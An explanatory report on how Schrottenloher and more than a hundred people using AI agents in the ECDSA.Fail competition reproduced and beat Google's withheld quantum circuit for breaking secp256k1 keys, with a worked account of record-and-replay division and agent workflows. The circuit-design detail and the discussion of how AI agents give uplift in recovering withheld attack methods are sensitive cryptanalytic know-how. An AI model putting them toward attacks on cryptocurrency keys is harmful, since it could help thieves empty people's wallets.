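# How AI agents reproduce and improve withheld technical results from partial public information

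## What did Google withhold, and what did it leave in public?

On 31 March 2026, Google announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography that secures Bitcoin and Ethereum with about a twentieth of the hardware previously estimated. Google published the size of the attack but withheld its design. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explained this decision to a general audience. The technical paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), replaced the design with a mathematical proof that it exists.

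Two months after Google withheld its design, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) gave a full description of one that needs nearly the same resources. Within months, more than a hundred people working with AI agents had reported better scores. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act, see the result and choose its next step. Many agents working in parallel on one problem form an agent swarm, whether or not another agent coordinates them.

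Research of this kind is dual-use, meaning it can protect people or harm them. A company can use Google's resource estimates to decide how soon to replace its cryptography, and a thief with a large enough quantum computer could use the design to empty wallets. Whether AI agents change the balance depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it. Uplift depends in turn on how much of the withheld result was already public, which in this case was a great deal.

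### Keys, curves and the quantum attack

Owning bitcoin means knowing a private key, which is a secret random 256-bit number k. The matching public key is a point on an elliptic curve. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the curve secp256k1, which consists of all pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + 7, where every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed 256-bit prime. A simple rule adds two points on the curve to give a third. Everyone uses the same base point P, and the public key Q is the sum of k copies of P, written [k]P.

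Repeated doubling makes it quick to compute Q from k. Recovering k from Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key* (Litinski, 2023) explains that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it on an ordinary computer. The signatures that authorise payments depend on Q being easy to compute from k but hard to reverse.

In 1994, Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that can recover the secret number k from the points P and Q. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, which is a weighted combination of 0 and 1, and a register of qubits can hold a superposition of many bit patterns. Shor's algorithm prepares a superposition of all pairs of numbers u and v and computes the point [u]P + [v]Q for every pair. Since Q is [k]P, that point equals [u + kv]P, so all pairs with the same value of u + kv give the same point. This creates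 a repeating pattern whose spacing depends on k. A Fourier transform, the standard tool for finding regular spacing, turns the pattern into numbers, and an ordinary computer can then calculate k from them with a single division.

Computing [u]P + [v]Q takes nearly all of the attack's resources. The quantum computer does it through a series of point additions, 512 if it works one bit at a time. With windowing, the circuit takes 16 bits of u or v at a time, looks up the corresponding multiple of P or Q in a table of 65,536 precomputed points, and adds it. This reduces the number of additions to 32. A table lookup can replace the first, and extra work on an ordinary computer afterwards makes the last three unnecessary, leaving 28. Reducing the resources needed for one point addition therefore reduces the total for the attack by nearly the same proportion.

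Point addition takes so many gates because it requires division. To add two points, the circuit must compute the slope of the line through them, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), and dividing remainders means finding an inverse modulo the prime. In Litinski's circuit, one inversion takes more than ten times as many gates as one multiplication, and the four inversions in his point addition account for about four fifths of its gates.

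Division also needs a lot of memory. A quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it cannot discard its intermediate results, and it must return every scratch qubit to zero before it finishes. The usual method of finding an inverse is a version of Euclid's algorithm, which takes hundreds of small steps and leaves a record of them in memory. In Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), the security researcher Keegan Ryan writes that this record takes up 512 extra qubits in one common family of circuits.

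### What the attack costs

Circuits of this kind are measured by how many logical qubits and Toffoli gates they use. A logical qubit is an error-corrected qubit that, as Babbush and Neven define it, consists of hundreds of error-prone physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. On an error-corrected machine, these gates are slow and resource-intensive enough to account for most of the running time.

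Trail of Bits gives a small example, a circuit that adds one to a three-bit number. It flips the top bit if both lower bits are 1 (a Toffoli gate), then flips the middle bit if the lowest bit is 1, and then flips the lowest bit. Given 101 (five), it leaves the top bit alone and flips the other two, giving 110 (six). The circuits Google withheld are lists of the same kind of instruction, up to 17 million operations long.

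There are two circuits, one built to save qubits and one built to save gates. The best estimates published before Google's made opposite trade-offs between the two. Litinski's had a comparatively low gate count but allowed 3,000 logical qubits. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) cut the number of qubits far below an earlier 2,124 but needed an enormous number of gates.

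| Estimate for one 256-bit key | Logical qubits, whole attack | Toffoli gates, whole attack | Toffoli gates, one point addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litinski | 3,000 | about 200 million | about 8.3 million |
| Chevignard and colleagues | about 1,100 as Google cites it | more than 100 billion | not comparable |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | at most 1,200 | at most 90 million | about 2.7 million |
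| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | at most 1,450 | at most 70 million | about 2.1 million |

The 50 million gates in Litinski's title is the count per key when an attacker breaks many keys and shares work between them. The 200 million is Babbush and colleagues' figure for his method on a single key. The figure of 1,100 qubits seems to come from a misprint, since corrected, and the right count for a 256-bit curve is nearer 1,193. If so, Google's lower-qubit circuit matched the smallest known attack in qubits while using roughly a thousandth of the gates.

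Google claims that a single point addition needs at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, or 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. Under the paper's formula for the totals, each of the 28 additions uses its own gates plus 3 × 2¹⁶ (about 197,000) for table lookups. That makes about 81 million gates for the circuit with fewer qubits and about 64 million for the one with fewer gates. The window adds 16 qubits, and Google then rounded the qubit and gate totals up.

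Babbush and colleagues put the improvement at roughly an order of magnitude in space-time volume, which is essentially the number of qubits times the number of gates. Multiplying out Litinski's round figures gives a factor closer to six. Either is a big improvement on a problem that specialists had worked on for two decades. By July 2026, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) had reduced the number of logical qubits further, to 835.

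The team estimates that, on hardware of the type Google builds, either circuit would run in 18 to 23 minutes and fit on fewer than half a million physical qubits. No existing machine is close to that size. An attacker could do the first half of the work in advance, because it does not involve the victim's key, and would then need 9 to 12 minutes to finish. Bitcoin takes an average of ten minutes to record a payment.

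### Google's reason for holding the circuits back

Until then, quantum researchers had published such circuits in full, including Google's own team for its attacks on RSA, the other widely used public-key system. Babbush and colleagues argue that this practice has to change because hostile actors could use a detailed blueprint to carry out attacks. They say it is now "a matter of public responsibility" to publish estimates of the computing resources an attack needs while withholding the details of how it works.

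The team argued that complete silence would have been worse. Blockchain owners who overestimate what an attack requires will believe they have a safety margin and put off moving to new signatures, which takes a long time. The team modeled its approach on coordinated disclosure in software security, where the finder of a flaw gives the people responsible some time to fix it before publishing the details. Software embargoes usually last a few months, but often longer for flaws that are hard to repair, such as hardware faults. The team puts elliptic-curve cryptography in that class.

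Babbush and Neven also argue that an alarming, unsupported claim about quantum attacks can itself damage a cryptocurrency, because a coin's value depends partly on people's trust in it. Announcing a figure of 1,200 qubits without evidence would have been such a claim. Google talked to the US government before publishing, and decided to give evidence for its numbers without releasing the circuits behind them.

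Gidney (2026), one of the nine authors, gives a later, more casual account in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. He recalls finding the more efficient point addition about a year earlier and planning to write it up as usual, until others questioned whether publishing was wise. He thought a code-breaking quantum computer could possibly exist within years (he puts the chance between 10 and 50 percent), in which case some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The proof was a compromise, and he says that he and his co-authors did not expect that compromise to last the year.

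### How the proof works

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits illustrate the idea with a program that takes two private numbers, adds them and prints the sum. Someone runs it and hands over a certificate that the program ran correctly and printed 5. Anyone can check the certificate without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

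Google did the same, with a circuit as the private input and a testing program in place of the addition. It used SP1, a tool from the company Succinct that can produce this kind of certificate for almost any ordinary program.

1. The program reads the secret circuit and computes its SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single instruction changes. The fingerprint becomes public, so Google cannot swap in another circuit later.
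2. It feeds the circuit's own bytes into a second hash function, SHAKE256, and uses the output as a stream of random numbers. From these it makes 9,024 test cases for point addition.
3. It simulates the circuit on every case. One wrong answer and the program halts without a result.
4. It counts the qubits, the total operations and the average number of Toffoli gates executed (an average, because some gates run only when an earlier measurement calls for them), and checks each count against a ceiling. The ceilings become public and the exact counts do not.
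5. SP1 keeps a record of the simulated processor at every clock cycle, billions of them, cuts the record into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece correct and merges the proofs. A last layer, called Groth16, shrinks the result to a short certificate and hides the private input.

The second step is there to stop cheating. If Google had picked the tests, it could have picked ones that a faulty circuit happens to pass. Because the tests are derived from the circuit, any change to the circuit produces a new set. A cheat could still keep altering an unimportant detail of a faulty circuit until it passed by chance, but using 9,024 tests makes this impractical. A circuit that is wrong on more than one percent of inputs passes them all with a probability of about 2⁻¹³⁰, and nobody has the computing power to try the roughly 2¹³⁰ variants needed.

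The certificate therefore shows that the circuit is right at least 99 percent of the time. Babbush and colleagues point out that if one percent of the values in the superposition are wrong, Shor's algorithm fails at most one percent of the time, which an attacker can tolerate. Allowing a few errors also helps when trying to make a circuit small.

The certificate covers one point addition, not the full attack, a gap that Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* examines at length. The rest of the attack is inferred from published techniques that nobody seriously disputes. Symbolic Software also wants an analysis of how small errors build up over 28 additions. That is a fair request, but even at the highest error rate the certificate permits, about a quarter of the superposition would end up wrong, which seems more a reason to run the attack again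 than to doubt it. The consultancy also worries that an error in the modular inversion could go unnoticed, but this looks mistaken, because the program tests inversion as part of the addition. The proof does not cover the estimate of half a million physical qubits, which depends on error rates that engineers have reached only in small systems.

A certificate is reliable only if the program behind it is sound. In April, Trail of Bits forged one by exploiting bugs in Google's testing code, which Google then fixed. Google's paper also notes that Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer able to run the secret circuit could fake the proof that the circuit exists.

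### Why an ordinary computer can test a quantum circuit

In general, nobody can simulate a circuit of more than a thousand qubits. A superposition over 1,175 qubits may involve up to 2¹¹⁷⁵ bit patterns, each with its own weight, and no computer could store them all.

Point addition is an exception because the function itself is classical, taking two points and returning one. In a real attack the circuit would act on a vast superposition of points, but a tester can give it one definite point at a time. The simulation then only has to track a single string of bits, much as in the example of adding one to five.

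The circuit also has to clear its scratch qubits. It can do this by running the calculation backwards, but that roughly doubles the number of gates. Measuring each scratch qubit in a way that doesn't reveal its value takes fewer gates. Half the time, this leaves the qubit clean. The other half, it also puts a minus sign on every branch of the superposition in which the qubit was 1. The circuit then has to repair the signs, which usually takes slightly fewer gates than the original calculation and sometimes far fewer. A simulator can imitate the measurement with a coin toss and record the sign. Schrottenloher explains that the state never involves more than two bit patterns at that point.

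Babbush and colleagues call circuits built only from these parts "kickmix" circuits. Using only such circuits made the zero-knowledge proof possible, because the testing program has to run on an ordinary processor. It also let anyone with an idea for a better point addition check, without a quantum computer, whether it worked and what resources it needed. This suits AI agents well, because an agent can make a change, run the test, read the score and try again.

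### What anyone could read

Google withheld the list of instructions and the arithmetic behind it. It left a good deal public, some of it on purpose and some because it had already been public for months.

The team concedes that the wording of the proof reveals both that the addition is a classical reversible circuit and that the attack uses windowing. Neither surprised specialists, because all earlier work used such circuits and all recent work used windowing. The appendix also gives the window size, the three table lookups in each addition, the 28 additions, the use of measurement to clear scratch qubits and the formulas for the total cost. Schrottenloher regards the entire structure from Shor's algorithm down to point addition as explicit in Google's paper. That left others to work out how to perform the addition itself, especially the division.

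The published resource figures were also a clue. A budget of 1,175 qubits holds about 4.6 numbers of 256 bits. The point being added to takes up two of them, one for each coordinate, so the division has to fit into the space of roughly 2.6. Trail of Bits worked with exactly this budget when they built their forgery. They also concluded from older papers that a circuit of the usual kind could not meet Google's number unless somebody had found a way to avoid the 512 qubits of trail. Someone who had never seen the circuit could therefore tell which part was new and how small it had to be. They could also be sure that an answer existed, which people working on an open problem normally cannot.

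Google also released the testing code, the certificates and the fingerprints of both circuits. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* calls this the first use of a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly, though Succinct sells the tool and so has a stake in the claim. The code shows verifiers what the certificates mean, and it also gives rivals a working simulator with a resource counter and examples of the circuit format.

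Google also left the authors' names public, so anyone curious about the secret circuit knew whose earlier work to read. The paper's public record lists six authors at Google, among them Ryan Babbush, Adam Zalcman, Craig Gidney and Tanuj Khattar, and one each at the University of California, Berkeley, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford. Several had written about quantum arithmetic for years, and a circuit that attacks a cryptographic key uses much the same adders, multipliers and table lookups as a harmless one.

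In October 2025 the team had released *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. It covers Decoded Quantum Interferometry, an algorithm that researchers hope will let a quantum computer beat ordinary ones on a task whose answer is easy to check. The algorithm doesn't threaten anyone's keys. The abstract describes new circuits that use less memory for the extended Euclidean algorithm, the standard way of finding an inverse. These circuits operate on polynomials, not the whole numbers used in secp256k1, but according to Gidney the paper already contained the key technique behind the circuits that Google withheld five months later.

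## Who recovered the hidden method, people or AI agents?

Based on the public record, a person recovered the hidden method. On 1 June 2026, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria in Rennes, released a preprint with a full design for point addition on secp256k1. It needs about 1.5 percent more qubits than Google's design and about 10 percent fewer gates. People working with AI agents had started on the same problem earlier, and two of them had already claimed to have achieved most of Google's result. But there is no sign that they had found the division method that made Google's circuit so small.

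A reconstruction uses public information to independently reach a withheld result, or one that performs equally well. Matching the result's score therefore counts, even without finding the method behind it. The early claim for agents was about the score rather than the method.

### The weekend reconstruction

Sreeram Kannan, the founder of EigenCloud, claimed that two young members of his team, both at Eigen Labs, had used agents to reproduce about 80 percent of Google's unpublished result over a weekend, according to a Foresight News report relayed by Coinlive. Gautham Anant, an undergraduate, first made existing circuits about twice as good. Gajesh Naik, who was 18, then reached 80 percent with his own cluster of agents. Kannan also launched a public challenge to go further.

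Coinlive doesn't say whether the 80 percent figure refers to qubits, gates or some combination of the two. It also doesn't give the date of the weekend or identify the circuit that Anant started from.

The challenge allows a rough check. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Anant, Naik and many of the contestants, describes how it worked. The challenge began on Saturday 30 May 2026. An evaluator program tests each submitted circuit and computes its Q×T score, which is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates executed. Lower scores are better. The starting circuit had 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 gates, for a score of 10.75 billion. Google's lower-gate circuit, with 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates, comes to 2.99 billion.

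The starting circuit scored 3.6 times as high as Google's, so it's hard to call it 80 percent of the way there on this measure. If the phrase means that Google's score was 80 percent of the weekend circuit's, the weekend circuit would have scored about 3.7 billion. A more generous reading would measure progress from Litinski's circuit, which scores roughly 25 billion by the same arithmetic. Covering 80 percent of the distance from there to Google's score would give about 7.4 billion, and the starting circuit's score was worse than that too.

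Counting only gates gives a figure closer to the claim. Litinski's point addition takes about 8.3 million Toffoli gates, and Google's lower-qubit version takes 2.7 million. The starting circuit, at 3.96 million, achieves 78 percent of that reduction. The closeness may be a coincidence. If the claim refers only to gates, it is roughly true, but it omits that the starting circuit needed more than twice as many qubits as Google's.

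It's also possible that Eigen Labs had a better circuit and didn't use it as the starting point. The project's source history holds 882 saved changes from before the competition, and Long and colleagues write that most of the optimisation techniques they later catalogued first appeared there. An organiser might start with a weaker circuit to leave contestants room to improve it. But the starting circuit still found inverses with an older two-pass procedure, Kaliski inversion, and it would have been odd to start the contest with that if the team already had the better method.

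The weekend is therefore decent evidence that two people with agents could improve known designs quickly, but very weak evidence that they had worked out what Google was hiding.

### How record-and-replay division works

The method Google hid was mostly a way to divide. The record-and-replay method, which papers also call dialog-GCD after the greatest common divisor that Euclid's algorithm finds, first appeared in the October 2025 paper on Decoded Quantum Interferometry by Tanuj Khattar and colleagues. It first runs Euclid's algorithm on the prime and the divisor and stores every decision. It then carries out the same decisions on another pair of numbers, one of which is the number to be divided.

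In Schrottenloher's version, each step acts on a pair (u, v) in which u is always odd:

1. If v is odd and smaller than u, swap the two.
2. If v was odd at the start of the step, subtract u from v.
3. Halve v.

The halving is always exact, because v is either already even or has just become the difference of two odd numbers. The circuit stores up to two bits per step, one for whether v was odd and one for whether a swap took place. These bits form a log that is enough to repeat the whole procedure or run it backwards.

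This example uses the prime 7 and the divisor 3. The middle column below shows the first stage in ordinary whole numbers. The right-hand column shows the same decisions applied to the pair (0, 1), keeping only remainders modulo 7.

| Decisions in this step | Recording | Replaying, modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (7, 3) | (0, 1) |
| Swap, subtract, halve | (3, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Halve | (3, 1) | (1, 5) |
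| Swap, subtract, halve | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |

Halving modulo 7 means multiplying by 4, because 2 × 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The first replayed step swaps (0, 1) to (1, 0), subtracts to get (1, −1), which is (1, 6) modulo 7, and halves the 6 to get 3. The replay ends at (5, 0), and 5 is the correct result for 1 divided by 3 modulo 7, since 3 × 5 is 15, which also leaves a remainder of 1.

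It works because, in every row, each number in the recording pair equals 3 times its partner in the replay pair, modulo 7. This is true at the start, where 7 matches 3 × 0 and 3 matches 3 × 1, and swapping, subtracting and halving both sides in the same way keeps it true. Once the first number of the recording pair reaches 1, its partner must be the number that gives 1 when multiplied by 3, modulo 7.

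The replay can also start from (0, 2) instead of (0, 1), which doubles every entry in the right-hand column and makes the last pair (3, 0). The 3 in that pair is 2 divided by 3, because 3 × 3 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The circuit can therefore divide any number directly, without first finding an inverse and multiplying by it. Running the same replay in reverse performs multiplication. Point addition needs one division, to get the slope of the line, and one multiplication later, so a single design does both.

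### Why this saves qubits

On an ordinary computer this wouldn't matter much, because the log would take up less than a hundred bytes. But in Shor's algorithm the divisor is in superposition, and different branches lead to different decisions, so the log has to stay in qubits until the circuit can clear it.

Older circuits in this family processed both columns of the table at once. They had to store the recording pair, the replay pair and the trail of decisions at the same time, and then ran the entire procedure backwards to clean up.

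Because the stages are separate, the replay pair doesn't exist yet while the first stage runs. The recording pair also shrinks during that stage. Each step removes about 1.4 bits from its two numbers combined and adds an average of 1.5 bits to the log, since the swap bit matters only when v is odd. The log can therefore grow into the qubits that the numbers free up. By the end, the pair is (1, 0) whatever the divisor was, so only the log still encodes the divisor. The circuit recovers the divisor afterwards by running the first stage in reverse.

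The circuit needs the most qubits during the replay, when it holds the log and one pair of 256-bit numbers. Schrottenloher's formula gives about 400 steps for a 256-bit prime. The average divisor needs only about 362, but a quantum circuit has a fixed length and must allow for slow cases. Extra steps do no harm, because half of 0 is 0. Three steps in a row have 27 possible combinations of decisions, which fit into five qubits, so the log takes about 667 qubits. Adding 512 for the pair gives 1,179, nearly all of the 1,192 qubits in his smaller circuit.

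The split also saves gates, because the recording stage has to run twice, once forwards and once in reverse, but the replay runs only once.

### What Schrottenloher built

Schrottenloher gave two versions of the circuit for secp256k1, as Google had. Google's figures are upper bounds, so its actual circuits may be slightly better than they appear here.

| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Q×T score |
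|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.17 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 2.85 billion |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.70 billion |

*Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the lower-gate design uses 1,462 qubits and 2^25.78 (about 58 million) Toffoli gates for the whole attack. Google's corresponding gate count is about 64 million.

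After moving the method from one field to the other, Schrottenloher had record-and-replay division and roughly Google's qubit count, but more gates, so he still had to reduce the gate count. He lowered it partly by comparing only the top 40 to 50 bits of two numbers, which gives the wrong answer so rarely that Shor's algorithm can tolerate it. He also used the fact that the prime behind secp256k1 is 2²⁵⁶ minus a comparatively tiny number, about 4.3 billion, so reducing a result modulo the prime mostly means adding that number. A version of the lower-qubit circuit that works for any prime takes about 3.6 million gates instead of 2.4 million. He believes some of these arithmetic circuits are new. The finished point addition gave the right answer on 10,000 random inputs, and he released the code.

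The division method was not new. Schrottenloher credits both of its main ideas to Khattar and colleagues: storing the decisions instead of carrying the second pair along, and starting the replay from an arbitrary number so that the division happens during the replay. Gidney gave the same account on the day the preprint came out: "He read our prior papers, and he put two and two together."

Gidney points to in-place multiplication, where the product overwrites one of the inputs, as the link between point addition and Decoded Quantum Interferometry, because it uses a large share of the resources in both. He says the team knew about the overlap when it released the proofs.

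Google had not released its circuits, so the main evidence that this is the hidden method, and not another that performs as well, is Gidney's statement that the key ideas are the same and the details a bit different. He was in a position to know. The qubit counts are also consistent with this. Google's two circuits differ by 250 qubits and Schrottenloher's by 254, close to the size of one 256-bit number. In Schrottenloher's design, a faster kind of adder uses those extra qubits during the replay, and he attributes the difference between Google's two versions to the same tradeoff.

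EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization* describes this as an independent rediscovery. It did not draw on the secret circuit, but it relied heavily on Google's public work. Schrottenloher was also unusually well placed to notice the connection. He had co-written the paper by Chevignard and colleagues on attacking elliptic curves with very few qubits, and one of its algorithms leaves behind a log much like this one, with the same number of bits per step. He found a more efficient way to store the log for the new circuit.

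He mentions no AI tools in the preprint, and he thanks four people for motivating discussions. He may still have used AI tools, since researchers don't always report them, but there is no evidence that an agent came up with the idea.

### What the agents did before the preprint

Long and colleagues traced the origins of the competition's techniques and report no case in its record of agents independently adapting the record-and-replay method to elliptic curves. Submissions that used it appeared only after Schrottenloher had published.

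Without the new method, contestants improved their starting circuit by packing scratch values more tightly, recomputing some numbers instead of storing them, and releasing qubits sooner. These changes reduced the circuit, which still used Kaliski inversion, from 2,715 qubits to about 2,002. The new method then reduced it to 1,168.

The competition's best score on 2 June, one day after the preprint, almost certainly came from the preprint's idea. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who co-wrote both Google's paper and the competition's, wrote that day that the score was already 8.4 percent better than Google's, according to EtherWorld. That is about 2.74 billion, slightly worse than Schrottenloher's 2.70 billion. A circuit with 2,002 qubits would have needed only about 1.37 million gates to score that well. Even in late July, after eight weeks of work with the better method, the lowest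 gate count among the competition's officially promoted circuits was 1.29 million.

The agents and their users seem to have turned a published design into a working competitor in about a day. That is impressive, but noticing that the design was possible is a different task.

Long and colleagues credit Khattar's team with the architecture and Schrottenloher with the adaptation, rather than crediting an agent. This finding deserves some trust because it is inconvenient for them. They argue that open competitions between people with agents are a good way to do research, and a conceptual breakthrough by an agent would have been their best example.

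But a competition's record includes only what people submitted and chose to write down. An agent could have suggested the connection to someone who ignored it, or to someone outside the competition who never published. It's also hard to rule out that a contestant had worked out part of the method by 1 June, but someone else finished first.

### Why did the agents miss it?

Long and colleagues offer four possible explanations: the models weren't capable enough, people hadn't searched very hard, the relevant paper used different terms and framed its problem differently, or the tools for finding and connecting papers were immature.

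The argument for a lack of ability is that making the connection took some abstraction. Khattar's circuits divide polynomials, and somebody had to see that the same trick would also help with whole numbers modulo a prime. Fast progress after the preprint is weak evidence against this, because implementing a method that somebody has spelled out is easier than finding it in another field. A submission after 26 July is slightly better evidence of ability. It combined record-and-replay with an older family of algorithms that use only the lowest bits of each number, so participants did eventually join ideas from separate literatures, though by then they had had two months of practice.

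It is plausible that people had put little effort into recovering the method with agents. The competition had been running for two days, over a weekend, and few people had joined. Schrottenloher had years of relevant experience and could have been working on the problem since Google's announcement two months earlier. Anyone with an agent had the same two months, but the only reported attempt with agents before the competition was by Eigen Labs, which spent a weekend on it and gave no date.

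Different terminology alone explains less. Khattar and colleagues wrote about polynomials and a quantum speed-up on a harmless task, and they called their log a "dialog", so a search for attacks on elliptic curves might well have missed their paper. But they name the extended Euclidean algorithm, the routine contestants were trying to shrink, in their abstract, and several of them also co-wrote Google's paper. An agent that searched for either the algorithm or their names should have found the work. Whether any agent looked depends partly on the tools, and Long and colleagues say nobody in the competition had yet built sophisticated tools for searching the literature across fields.

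All four explanations predict two days with no sign of the method. The method was public from 1 June, so later submissions can't show whether agents would have found it in another week or never. The explanations also overlap, since a stronger model can make up for poor tools, and a long enough search can make up for a mismatch in vocabulary.

The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to withhold a technical result. If the models lacked the ability to recover the method, a similar secret is safe from them until better models arrive. If they only lacked a decent way to search the literature, it may be safe only until someone sets one up, which could take as little as an afternoon.

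Telling these explanations apart would require an experiment without the preprint, using models trained before June 2026 with no access to anything published since. Researchers could give some agents Khattar's paper, others only a search tool, and others the same tool with far more time. If agents given the paper still failed to use it, the likely cause would be a lack of ability. If they succeeded and the others didn't, the problem would be finding the paper.

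## How did more than a hundred people and their agents improve the circuit?

Once Schrottenloher had published the method, most of the remaining work was engineering, which agents were good at. Between 30 May and 26 July 2026, more than a hundred people took part in ECDSA.Fail, generally leaving the coding and testing to their agents. They cut the best score from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, half of Google's score. Most of them built on each other's work, because the competition let everyone start from everyone else's latest circuit.

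### The rules

Eigen Labs put the code for the starting circuit in a public repository, along with the evaluator that scored every entry. Contestants could change the circuit but not the evaluator. The task was to add two points on secp256k1, one held in qubits and the other known in advance.

The evaluator works much like the testing program behind Google's proof, and also derives its 9,024 test cases from the circuit itself. For each case, it checks that the answer is right, that the scratch qubits have returned to zero and that no stray minus signs remain. Contestants could run it on their own computers, so an agent could test an idea without waiting for a person to check it.

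When a submission beat the existing record, the organisers published its source code, its score, the contributor's name and the AI model the contributor declared. Anyone could then download the new circuit and build on it. Contestants could talk on Slack and Telegram. Separate rankings for the fewest qubits and the fewest gates gave people a reason to explore designs that did badly on the combined score.

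By the cutoff on 26 July, the competition's server had logged 826 submissions. It accepted 412 and rejected 253, and the other 161 failed. People probably made far more attempts that they never submitted.

Parts of this format existed before ECDSA.Fail. Long and colleagues point to players of the puzzle game Opus Magnum, who keep public records of their best solutions. They also credit Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a 2026 code repository in which an agent edits a program, runs a fixed test and keeps the change if the score improves. In ECDSA.Fail, many people ran that loop at once, using different models and methods, and pooled their results. Long and colleagues call this "open autoresearch".

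### One cycle of work

A contestant's agents began by downloading the latest accepted circuits and reading the code changes and notes that came with them. Then they chose a starting point, which was often the current record holder but could be a circuit with fewer qubits and more gates, or a worse design that seemed to have more room for improvement.

Next, the agents measured where the circuit used its qubits and gates, and proposed changes. Each proposal went to an agent with its own copy of the code, so that a failed experiment couldn't damage anything else. The agent made the change and ran a quick test first, such as trying a version of the arithmetic with numbers small enough to check every possible input. Only changes that passed went through the full evaluator.

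Many attempts failed. A wrong answer, a scratch qubit left at 1 and a stray minus sign have different causes, so agents sorted failures by type and traced each one back to the first error. They then repaired the smallest faulty part. Without this diagnosis, they could spend hours adjusting settings to compensate for a bug they hadn't identified.

If a change worked, an agent rebuilt the circuit from a clean copy, measured it again and compared it with the leaderboard, which might have changed in the meantime. If the circuit was still an improvement, the contestant submitted it. If it was accepted, it became the new starting point for everyone else. The agents also wrote down what they had learned, including from failed changes, and began again.

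Long and colleagues assembled this cycle from the prompts, scripts and logs that participants shared. No single participant did all of it.

### How participants organised their agents

Two arrangements were common. In one, several research agents came up with ideas and ran small experiments, while an engineering agent turned the promising ideas into clean code. In the other, a coordinating agent gave each worker a narrow task, such as testing one idea or searching the literature on one question, and then combined their findings.

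Both arrangements keep each agent's context short. An agent's context is the text it works from, including its instructions and the record of its work so far. In a long session, the context fills up with abandoned ideas and old error messages, which can mislead the agent. Coordinators therefore gave each worker a fresh context and asked for a brief conclusion instead of a full account of its work.

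A worker that starts with a fresh context knows nothing about what earlier workers learned, so participants kept notes in files. Some of these were "skills", reusable instructions for a recurring job such as lowering the peak number of qubits or diagnosing a failed circuit. When an agent discovered a new trick or a new kind of failure, it could add the lesson to the relevant skill.

Other files recorded every experiment, including its assumptions and the reason it failed. The assumptions mattered because the circuit kept changing. An idea that failed in June because two values needed the same qubits might work in July, after somebody had moved one of the values. Recording only "doesn't work" would have discouraged anyone from trying the idea again.

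Some contestants had agents monitor their rivals' work. These agents compared each new public submission with the one before it, identified the change that produced the gain, and judged whether it would help elsewhere. Many contestants kept developing their own branch and took only the parts of a new record that suited it, which stopped the whole competition from converging on one design.

Participants also had models from different families, including GPT, Claude, Grok, GLM and Kimi, review each other's conclusions. A model trained by another company may notice a mistake that the first model would probably miss again. Claimed improvements still had to be reproduced in a separate copy of the code before anyone relied on them.

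Agents could work toward a standing goal for long periods using built-in commands in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. People stepped in mainly when progress stalled. They moved the agents to a different part of the circuit, gave them new background material or ended the attempt.

Participants also let agents make the circuit worse temporarily. An agent told to lower the score normally rejects any change that raises it. This rules out rebuilding a large component, because a half-rebuilt one nearly always scores badly or fails. Some participants told their agents to restructure first and repair later. Others asked what conditions a promising idea would need to work, then had agents look for ways to meet them.

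These are the practices of successful participants. Nobody compared teams that used a practice with similar teams that didn't, so it's hard to know which ones mattered, though fresh contexts and failure logs have an obvious rationale.

At least one participant tried training a smaller model on the task instead of using the elaborate setup. The training examples were efficient, correct pieces of circuit generated with the evaluator. Performance levelled off and did not improve with a larger model, reinforcement learning or more reasoning before each answer. Long and colleagues suggest that access to tools and repeated feedback may matter more here than training a model to reproduce a fixed procedure. That is plausible, but one unsuccessful attempt with few published details is weak evidence.

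The shared code seems to have mattered a great deal, because knowing the right method wasn't enough without the hundreds of smaller savings in that code. One contestant's log, *secp256k1 Point-Addition Challenge with Lumbda Attack*, compares the contestant's own circuit with the leader's at two points in the competition. Between those points, the contestant cut the gate count from 23.6 million to 16.2 million but still needed 4,886 qubits, while the leading score fell from 2.40 billion to 1.97 billion. The contestant was also using record-and-replay division, yet the improved circuit still scored seven times as badly as the one the organisers had handed out at the start.

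### From 2,715 qubits to 1,151

The best circuit at the cutoff used 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 gates, down from 2,715 and 3,960,753 at the start, and its score was 86.1 percent lower. Long and colleagues divide this progress into three stages by how the circuit found inverses and what was using up its qubits.

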